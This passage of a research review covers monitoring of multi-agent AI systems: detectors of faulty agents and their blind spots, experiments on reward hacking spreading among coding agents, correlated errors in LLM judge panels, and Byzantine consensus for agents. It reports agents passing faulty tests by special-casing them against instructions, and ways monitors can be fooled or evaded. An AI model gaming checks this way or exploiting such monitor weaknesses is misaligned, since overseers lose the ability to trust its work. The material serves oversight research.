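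Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and faulty agents that fail in different ways may not pull the average in one direction. But a minority can sometimes pull it far enough to cause problems. XG-Guard's word-level average is sensitive to a few unusual phrases, so it can end up resembling the attackers. When Pan and colleagues averaged the word and response scores, the AUC for tool attacks in a chain fell from 0.996 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Without the word scores, the AUC was 0.91.

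Their solution is to calculate the final score as

s = a + Cov(a, b) × b,

where *a* is the normalised response score and *b* the normalised word score. If the two rank the agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and the formula reverses the word score. This works as long as the response score is right. If most agents are faulty and the response score is itself reversed, the correction will bring the word score into line with the wrong answer.

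Contact between agents can also turn a faulty minority into a majority. In the DeepSeek-V3 star network, the share of agents behaving incorrectly or maliciously rose from 25 to 74 percent, so an average taken after three undefended rounds would probably reflect the faulty agents' behavior. The detectors run after every round, so they normally act while sound agents are still the majority. A detector that misses the attackers early on may be unable to identify them later.

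### Standards from outside the conversation

A detector can replace a moving average with a standard that the current team cannot influence. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard from past runs without attacks. Before a message reaches its recipient, the software adds it to a description of the recipient's role, memory, tools and history. A graph neural network then approximates how the message would affect the rest of the team. Another network, trained on the clean runs, tries to reconstruct the resulting vectors, and a large reconstruction error means the message would put the team in an unfamiliar state.

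To decide what counts as large, SAIGuard takes the errors from the clean runs and calculates their median *m* and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. The threshold is

τ = m + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve. If the median error were 1.0 and the MAD 0.2, the software would flag errors above 1.89. Shi and colleagues calculate the threshold from the same runs they used for training. A network usually reconstructs its training data better than new data, so harmless new messages may exceed the threshold more often than intended.

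SAIGuard blocks suspicious messages from outside the team. If somebody has altered a message between two sound agents, SAIGuard deletes it and has the sender write it again. Both agents keep their links, so a false alarm does less harm than it does with XG-Guard.

In tests with eight agents and three attacks, SAIGuard had a precision of 98.4 percent and a recall of 99.0 percent on one set of memory attacks. If three in every eight messages were harmful, these figures mean it flagged about 1 percent of the harmless ones. If only one message in a thousand were harmful, and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about one in eleven flagged messages would be harmful.

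Across four kinds of attack, including altered messages, an average of 34.6 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence. The average was 17.4 percent with G-Safeguard, 16.5 percent with XG-Guard and 5.4 percent with SAIGuard. Most of SAIGuard's lead over XG-Guard comes from memory attacks, which succeeded 3.4 percent of the time against SAIGuard and 39.0 percent against XG-Guard. But Pan and colleagues had tested XG-Guard on memory attacks from the same source, with the same language model, and their four results average 4.3 percent. The two papers evidently ran or scored the attacks differently, so SAIGuard's advantage may be much smaller than it appears.

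The second outside standard is a written description of what each agent should do. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate overseer based on language models that reads the whole interaction, including messages, tool calls and records of each step. The overseer compares each agent's behaviour with its declared role, a security policy and a library of known attack sequences. People review the policy and some of the alerts.

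One of the two case studies is an email assistant with three agents, which sort messages, summarise them and write replies. A malicious email causes the replying agent to request calendar details that its role does not require. SentinelAgent can flag this even if every other agent treats the request as normal. Like the Pisa scheme for robots, it compares behaviour with known rules.

He and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise the overseer. They report that it detected the attacks in both case studies, but these results are not enough to estimate how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

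| Detector | What it reads | Standard | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Messages | Labelled attacks | Cuts outgoing links |
| XG-Guard | Messages and their individual words | Average of the current team | Cuts all links |
| SAIGuard | Messages, roles, memories and tools | Past clean runs | Blocks or replaces the message |
| SentinelAgent | Messages, tool calls and execution records | Roles, policies and known attacks | Raises an alert and can intervene |

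### How cheating spreads through a team

In the tests above, the researchers planted the attackers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether ordinary agents pick up reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in.

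Each agent received a programming problem with a visible test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code failed the test. The instructions forbade altering the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. An agent that cheated made the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input.

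Agents in a team could also open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted successful cheats and rejected correct code.

Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which had its own effect. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents given that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it. But most agents that saw an accepted cheat still cheated when Vaid removed the sentence (68 of 84, compared with 81 of 84 when both were present).

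Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Agents seem to treat an acceptance label as permission, but the code also shows them a method that works, and they can still see it after a rejection.

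The habit could also carry over to a new problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on the next problem 70 percent of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record had been empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39 against 32 percent).

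Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the remaining agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

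Some of this cheating began without copying. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so most of the first 11 percent could not have seen its code. Vaid found a possible reason in a separate experiment. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

The evidence from networks is also narrow, despite the large number of agents. Cheating spread on only one problem, and on the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. About four-fifths of the agents in the whole study ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments measure how cheating spreads more than how often it starts.

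Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### When the honest agent is the outlier

These results matter for any detector that compares each agent with the group. If honest agents are again placed at 0 and cheating agents at 1, a team of 16 in which 15 agents (94 percent) cheat has an average of 0.94. The honest agent is 0.94 away from that average and the others are 0.06 away, so a detector based on distance would isolate the honest agent. In a network where 30 percent cheat, the overall average is still closer to 0 than to 1, but the average of one agent's neighbours may not be.

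Nobody has tested XG-Guard on Vaid's teams, and the real vectors might behave differently. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the cheats may not form a tight group. But a message explaining that a test is faulty looks very different from a finished program, and would probably stand out among 15 submissions that pass.

Isolating the honest agent would also block its warnings, which can reduce cheating. When an unlabelled record contained a cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated if there was no warning, and 18 of 84 cheated if an honest agent had posted one in the team chat. In a later experiment with one cheater in the record, the number of agents that cheated fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated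 after reading one. A detector that silences unusual messages could therefore block a warning before the cheat is accepted, when it would be more effective.

A fixed standard would not shift as more agents began to cheat, but it could treat cheating as normal from the start. SAIGuard must be trained on past runs that are free of harmful behaviour. If engineers selected those runs with the automatic check from Vaid's experiments, they would include cheats that the check had accepted, and SAIGuard would learn to treat them as normal. G-Safeguard would need labelled examples of cheating, since it did poorly on a kind of attack that was not in its training data.

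Blocking a cheat before other agents see it looks more promising than labelling it as rejected. Vaid did not test this but suggests that future studies remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

### What agents can observe of one another

In the tests of G-Safeguard and XG-Guard, agents saw one another's messages. Vaid's agents saw their teammates' finished code, usually with a label, and sometimes saw a chat. They could not watch a teammate work because each agent had a private copy of the task. SentinelAgent, which is outside the team, had access to tool calls and step-by-step records.

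Two cars on the same street measure the scene separately, which these agents mostly cannot do. The second car's camera records the woman at the crossing whether or not the first car has reported her. An agent's answer is closest to a separate measurement in the first round, before it has read anyone else's reasons. If all eight agents agree in round three, some may have worked out the answer and others may simply have adopted it. A system that needs independent evidence should therefore keep the first-round answers, much as cars can avoid double counting by sharing only what their own sensors have measured.

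Connected cars can clearly tell when their maps conflict, because a patch of road can't be both empty and occupied at the same moment. Two language-model agents, however, can write very different programs that are both correct, or give different reasons for the same right answer. A difference between their texts is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a conflict between two maps.

Agents also have no equivalent of the "unknown" areas on CAD's maps. If an agent does not mention a mistake in a teammate's code, it may have checked the code and found nothing, or it may never have opened the file. Records of tool calls could help by showing which files an agent opened and which tests it ran. Software could then ignore an agent's silence about code it never checked.

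Even a complete record would not correct a faulty test that the whole team relies on. All of Vaid's agents could run the visible tests themselves, but rerunning a test with a wrong expected answer only gave the same wrong result, just as a second look through a misaligned roadside camera repeats the first error. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would give an external check if those tests were correct. Agents could also compare the problem description with the visible test and notice that the two disagreed.

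## How much independent evidence a panel of models holds

Agents can make the same mistake even when they have not read one another's answers. Researchers have measured how often this happens in panels of language models that judge the same material separately. Developers use such panels to grade other models' work and usually accept the majority verdict.

### Condorcet's theorem and where it needs independence

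The argument for trusting a majority goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter is right with probability *p*, above one half, and the voters err independently. The majority's accuracy then rises toward certainty as the panel grows. If *p* is below one half, enlarging the panel makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

With three voters, all three are right with probability *p*³ and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore right with probability

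3p² − 2p³.

For *p* = 0.8 this is 0.896. With nine such voters, the majority is right 98 percent of the time.

The calculation uses independence when it multiplies *p* by itself. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) replaces that step by letting the chance of a correct answer vary from case to case, as Eckhardt and Lee did for programs. If this chance follows a Beta distribution and ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors, a majority of three is right with probability

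M = [p² + ρp(1 − p)] × [3 − ρ − 2p(1 − ρ)] / (1 + ρ).

Setting ρ to 0 gives Condorcet's value, and setting it to 1 gives *p*, the accuracy of one voter. For *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, the majority is right 82.5 percent of the time, so the two extra voters add 2.5 percentage points instead of the 9.6 they would add if ρ were 0.

The paper applies this to stock-trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96. The majority vote of the three models was right 59.9 percent of the time, about as often as one of them alone, whereas three independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

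### Nine judges, about two votes

Trading calls may be an extreme case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. Each item in the main dataset, MNLI, is a pair of sentences, and the models judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The study used 1,000 items from MNLI and 1,000 from each of two similar datasets.

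For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, which Leslie Kish described in 1965, converts this average into an effective number of votes. If *k* judges' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation φ, the variance of their mean is σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

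n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The same calculation applies to averaging two cars' position estimates, where correlation also limits the gain. Five judges provide the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same average correlation could never bring the total to three.

To measure how much the correlation weakens the panel, Kohli simulated judges that voted independently but had the real judges' error rates, including the difference between items people found easy and items they found hard. The last row of the table comes from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers.

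| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beats its best member, though nobody can identify that member without knowing the right answers. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy slightly.

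Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. The nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 percent. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent of such items. A supervisor who reviewed only the items on which the judges disagreed would have missed all 29 errors.

Some of the answers counted as errors may not be wrong. All nine judges differed from the human majority on 51 items, 36 of which were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people chose the same label.

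Kohli attributes 6.8 percent of the gap on MNLI to shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed. This measure misses items that are easy for people but hard for every model, so the true share could be larger. A comparison with human labels suggests how much difficulty matters. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each MNLI item. They were worth 5.79 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.08. Because the draws were independent for any given item, that correlation comes entirely from some items being harder or more ambiguous than others. The models' correlation was almost five times as high.

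### What the effective number measures

Studies of other panels have found similar counts. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) collected 16 votes per panel on which version of a web page or product would win a trial with real users. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) ran 32 models on the three sentence datasets that Kohli used.

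| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models, three sentence datasets | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Li and colleagues, 32 models, same datasets | – | 2.0–2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, 16 votes per panel | 0.34–0.51 | 1.9–2.6 |
| *Unanimously Bullish*, 3 models | 0.96 | 1.03 |

In the trial-prediction study, judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times as strongly as any of them agreed with the actual outcomes. The study correlated votes, not errors, so the correlation would also be high if the judges were all right, but their lower agreement with the outcomes shows that they were not.

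The count also depends on what the panel is for. Suppose 60 percent of people choose one label, 30 percent another and 10 percent a third. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, choosing either minority label counts as the same error, even though the two labels depart from human opinion in different directions. Li and colleagues found that the 32 models' label shares reproduced the human shares as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels did. Measured by how varied the models' departures from the human shares were, the panel matched 4.2 to 6.5 labels. The models in a panel can therefore make several kinds of mistake while their average still differs from the human shares.

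The effective number of 2.18 is based on the variance of an average and uses only the correlations between pairs of models. The accuracy of a majority also depends on how often three or more models fail together, so the majority is not necessarily as accurate as a vote among two independent judges.

### A common factor and its error floor

Predicting those larger failures requires a model of what the judges share. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, borrow one from credit risk, where a recession can make many borrowers default together. Each judge *i* has a hidden score on each case,

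Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

where *W* and all the εᵢ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. *W* is the same for every judge and represents whatever makes the case misleading to all of them. The term εᵢ is judge *i*'s own variation. The judge is right if Zᵢ is no higher than *c* = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve, which makes its overall accuracy *p*. The parameter ρ is called the latent correlation because it relates the hidden scores instead of the votes.

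In an unlimited panel, the judges' own variations balance out, so only *W* matters. More than half of the judges are right when √ρ W is below *c*, and the majority is wrong when *W* exceeds c/√ρ. The probability of that is

Φ(−c/√ρ).

For an accuracy of 0.8, *c* is 0.842. With a latent correlation of 0.6, √ρ is 0.775 and *c*/√ρ is 1.087. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.087 about 14 percent of the time, so even an unlimited panel errs that often, compared with 20 percent for one judge and about 2 percent for nine independent ones.

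| Latent correlation | Error of an unlimited majority, each judge 80% accurate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.24 | 4% |
| 0.60 | 14% |
| 0.85 | 18% |
| 1 | 20% |

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, 20 of them openly available and 8 commercial. The models approved or rejected factual claims, worked mathematics solutions, short programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. For pairs of open models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.6, and the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from 0.24 to 0.85.

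The two studies roughly agree, although they use different correlation scales. For judges that are 80 percent accurate, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation between errors of about 0.37, close to Kohli's 0.391.

The floor assumes that every judge has the same accuracy and the same correlation with the others. It corresponds to the common-cause term βQ for cars, except that a bad draw of *W* makes every judge more likely to err without forcing all of them to. A different assumption about the shared factor would give a different floor even if the pairwise correlations stayed the same. Still, the general approach fits the data. Using a separate correlation for each pair, Li and Hai estimated the parameters on half the items and predicted the panels' losses on the other half. This explained 97 percent of the variation, compared with 84 percent when assuming independence.

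### Asking the same model again

A developer can also form a panel by asking one model the same question several times with some randomness in its output. Li and Hai asked each model three times per item. The median latent correlation between a model's own answers was 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of the three answers reduced average loss by only 0.001, so the two extra answers were of almost no use as a check.

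The models in that test gave one-word verdicts. When five of them could reason before judging factual claims, the correlation between a model's repeated answers fell to about 0.80, still far above the 0.38 between different models that reasoned about the same kind of claim.

Reasoning has mixed effects on panels of different models. Li and Hai found that it lowered the estimated correlation among eleven open models on all four of their tasks, though the drop in mathematics was within the margin of error. They found no clear change among the eight commercial models. In Kohli's panel, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the majority vote's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

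### Good cases, bad cases and the cost of each mistake

A panel of judges can reject good work or approve bad work, and the judges may share one kind of mistake more often than the other. One judge might reject a good program for its style and another because of a misreading, while most models might overlook the same plausible error in a bad program. Li and Hai therefore estimate one correlation for good cases and another for bad ones. The averages were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.60, but the two correlations often differed for individual pairs of models. Some pairs were more correlated on bad cases, especially when checking facts and common misconceptions.

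Such a difference can make unanimous approval evidence that the work is bad. In an invented example, nine judges each approve good work 75 percent of the time, independently. Each approves bad work 25 percent of the time, mostly because a fifth of bad cases contain an error that all nine overlook. Each judge independently approves only 6.25 percent of the other bad cases. All nine approve a good case with probability 0.75⁹, or 7.5 percent, and a bad one with probability 20 percent. Exactly eight approve in 22.5 percent of good cases and almost no bad ones. A single dissenting vote is therefore reassuring, because it shows that the case does not contain an error that all nine overlook.

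The number of approvals to require also depends on the cost of each mistake. Li and Hai minimise

R = (share of good work rejected) + κ × (share of bad work approved),

where κ is the odds that a piece of work is bad, multiplied by the cost of approving bad work relative to the cost of rejecting good work. If one piece in five is bad, the odds are 1 to 4. If approving it costs 16 times as much as rejecting a good piece, κ is 4.

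For five independent judges that each approve 80 percent of good work and 25 percent of bad work, the results are:

| Approvals required | Good work rejected | Bad work approved | R for κ = 1 | R for κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A simple majority is best when κ is 1, and requiring four approvals is best when κ is 4. Correlation between judges changes these figures most for the strictest rule, which requires five approvals. If the judges always voted alike, that rule would let through 25 percent of bad work instead of 0.1 percent.

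### Why strong models err alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

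Even unrelated models would agree on errors more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, having the same developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement, but expected agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

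Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar capability from other developers, and their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

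Neither study establishes the cause. Developers may train their models on much the same text and refine them in similar ways. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. A strong model makes few real errors, so a larger share of its apparent errors may be on questions where the key is wrong, and other strong models would be marked wrong on those questions too.

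Whatever their cause, shared errors affect how models grade one another. A judge that shares a model's misconception marks the wrong answer as right. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model's answers correct 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 against 41 percent). Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, adjusted for answer quality and found that judges from four families favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's make-up changed the results of 18.5 percent of the comparisons, relative to a panel balanced across families.

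### What mixing families recovers

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different developers makes their judgments more independent. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and the whole panel did better than any single judge. In Kohli's study, the two same-family pairs each had a correlation of about 0.44 and the other pairs averaged 0.39, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Li and Hai found no clear advantage for mixed pairs after adjusting for the models' abilities.

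Lower correlation helps only if accuracy holds up. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study false agreement, where two models both accept the same false claim. The formula for two cars that miss the same pedestrian also applies here. With different error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it becomes

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

In a set of 15 models, pairing two from different families instead of the same one reduced the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Simple classifiers extracted each model's verdict from its internal activations. If both models had an error rate of 20 percent, the lower correlation would reduce false agreement, where both are wrong, from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. If the model from the other family had an error rate of 25 percent, false agreement would be 9.5 percent, and almost all of the benefit would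 disappear. In the actual data, pairing across families reduced false agreement from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of classifier but increased it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Across three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and this check alone could prove an error in at least 2 to 11 percent. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

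Choosing judges by their measured errors works better than choosing them by brand. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases they tried, the new panel was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and 25 to 56 percent more varied in its mistakes. The judges they removed ranked among the top six but duplicated other members, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Li and colleagues needed correct answers to find these panels and scored them on the same items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

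Larger panels can help too. When Li and Hai expanded randomly chosen panels from 3 to 25 models, average loss fell by 21 percent for factual claims, 13 percent for code and 11 percent for common misconceptions. It rose by 3 percent for mathematics, where many of the smaller models did little better than guessing. *SynthAVE* and these results show that panels can be useful. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges on seven sets of graded answers and found that the median score of several judges never clearly beat the best single judge.

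### What weighting and outside checks recover

Giving better judges more weight recovers little of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes. In Kohli's study, weighting judges by their known accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7 percent. This method has the same weakness as a car's trust score, since judges that repeat one another's mistakes look reliable. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but made the AlphaNLI result worse than a simple majority vote did.

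Li and Hai measured how much it helps to account for correlation between judges when choosing how many approvals to require. Requiring a simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number based on how serious each kind of error is, while assuming the judges were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. Accounting for correlation therefore contributed 1.73 points of the 9.48-point reduction, or 18 percent, and the rest came from considering the seriousness of the errors.

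Evidence from outside the panel can help more. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 programs without running them, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Accuracy rose from 82.44 to 85.62 percent. One vote can change a majority of seven only when the count is 4 to 3, so the whole gain came from the 16 percent of programs with that margin. The panel's effective number of votes hardly changed in Shu's analysis, which shows that an addition can be useful without changing this number much.

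The replacement could not correct the 370 of 569 errors on which at least five judges had agreed. Using the partial test run alone gave 87.60 percent, better than either version of the vote. The comparison favours the tests, because the full set of the same tests defined which programs were correct.

### Judging a text and watching an agent

All these studies measure judgments of prepared material, such as a sentence, a program or a question with a known answer. None measures how well several agents observe another agent's conduct. Every judge in the studies reads the same complete item, but agents in a team might see different tool calls and files, which could make their errors less alike, or read one another's messages, which could make their errors more alike. A compromised agent could also choose actions that most models overlook, while benchmark items do not adapt to the panel.

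Engineers could measure the correlation between the models' misses much as they could for cars, by comparing the models' separate verdicts on recordings of agents at work. The actions in those recordings would have to be labelled harmful or harmless, either by people or from the actions' effects. Harmful actions are usually rare, so engineers would need many recordings to estimate how often every reviewer misses the same one.

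## What a vote can and cannot guarantee

When models vote on a piece of work, a program usually collects and counts the answers. If the models exchange and count the votes themselves, some may also lie about what others told them. Computer scientists designed consensus protocols for this situation, and some researchers now propose using them for AI agents that approve one another's actions.

### What Byzantine agreement promises

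*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some may be traitors. The generals stand for computers, and the traitors for faulty ones that may send different values to different recipients.

The problem reduces to one commander sending an order to several lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

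- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

The generals should also avoid a bad plan, but Lamport and colleagues do not define one. They suggest that the generals decide by majority vote. A few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and Lamport and colleagues argue that neither choice could then be called bad. This assumes that the loyal generals' opinions are a good guide. If fog makes most of them underestimate the enemy, they can vote overwhelmingly for a disastrous attack even if none of them is a traitor.

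### Why one traitor requires four generals

A single traitor among three generals can prevent agreement. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent contradictory orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A disloyal commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

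Adding a fourth general solves this. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three orders, so they make the same decision.

Tolerating *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals. If 3*m* were enough, three generals could each simulate *m* of them and solve the three-general problem, which has no solution.

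Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, because a lieutenant can then show the others two conflicting orders signed by the commander. But this only works if messages have a known maximum delay. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why a network with unpredictable delays can tolerate faults in fewer than a third of its participants, even with signatures. If *f* of *n* participants may be faulty, a computer cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, since the faulty ones may never answer. But the *f* participants that haven't replied may be honest and slow, in which case *f* of the replies it has may be false. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* must exceed 3*f*.

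Castro and Liskov also assume that participants fail independently. They recommend giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already shown that separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs.

Even if every assumption holds, a vote guarantees only agreement. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, their solution can only "guarantee that all processors use the same input value". For an important input, they recommend using several sensors, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system.

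### Two frozen sensors against a working one

Several sensors are not enough if most of them share a fault. An Airbus A321 has three vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes a November 2014 flight from Bilbao on which two of the vanes froze at almost the same angle.

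The flight computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject one that is too far away. Suppose the two frozen vanes both show 4.5 degrees and the working one correctly shows 1.5. The average is 3.5, so the working vane is 2 degrees away and the frozen ones are each 1 degree away. When the frozen vanes agree exactly, the working vane is always twice as far from the average as each of them.

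The computers used only the first two vanes unless they had rejected one, and those two were frozen. As the aircraft sped up, the stuck reading exceeded the limit for that speed, and the protection against stalling pushed the nose down. The aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute when the captain took over. About a minute after the protection became active, the computers rejected the working vane, and a cockpit message listed it as faulty. Ground technicians later reviewed the readings and suspected the other two. The crew switched off the unit connected to one of them, which disabled the protection, and landed safely.

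An Airbus A320 had crashed near Perpignan in 2008 after a similar fault, killing all seven people on board. According to *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its sensors. Water inside two of them froze, and both stuck at the same value while the third still worked. This disabled the stall protection, and the crew lost control while demonstrating it at low altitude. The crash had other causes, including an improvised test programme. A Byzantine protocol would not have corrected the readings in either case, because the computers could all have agreed on the frozen sensors' readings.

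### Language models as generals

The theory also assumes that loyal participants carry out the protocol correctly. Ordinary programs usually do, but language models may not. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Even when no agent tried to interfere, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Most of the other runs ran out of time.

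In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used ordinary code to filter the proposals that agents considered while trying to agree on a number. Before each of 15 honest agents chose its next number, the filter removed the lowest and highest proposals, as many from each end as there were disruptive agents. With two disruptive agents and no filter, between 0% and 80% of runs ended in agreement, depending on how random the model's output was. With the filter, every run did. The disruptive agents always pushed towards the extremes, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent proposing less extreme numbers might evade it.

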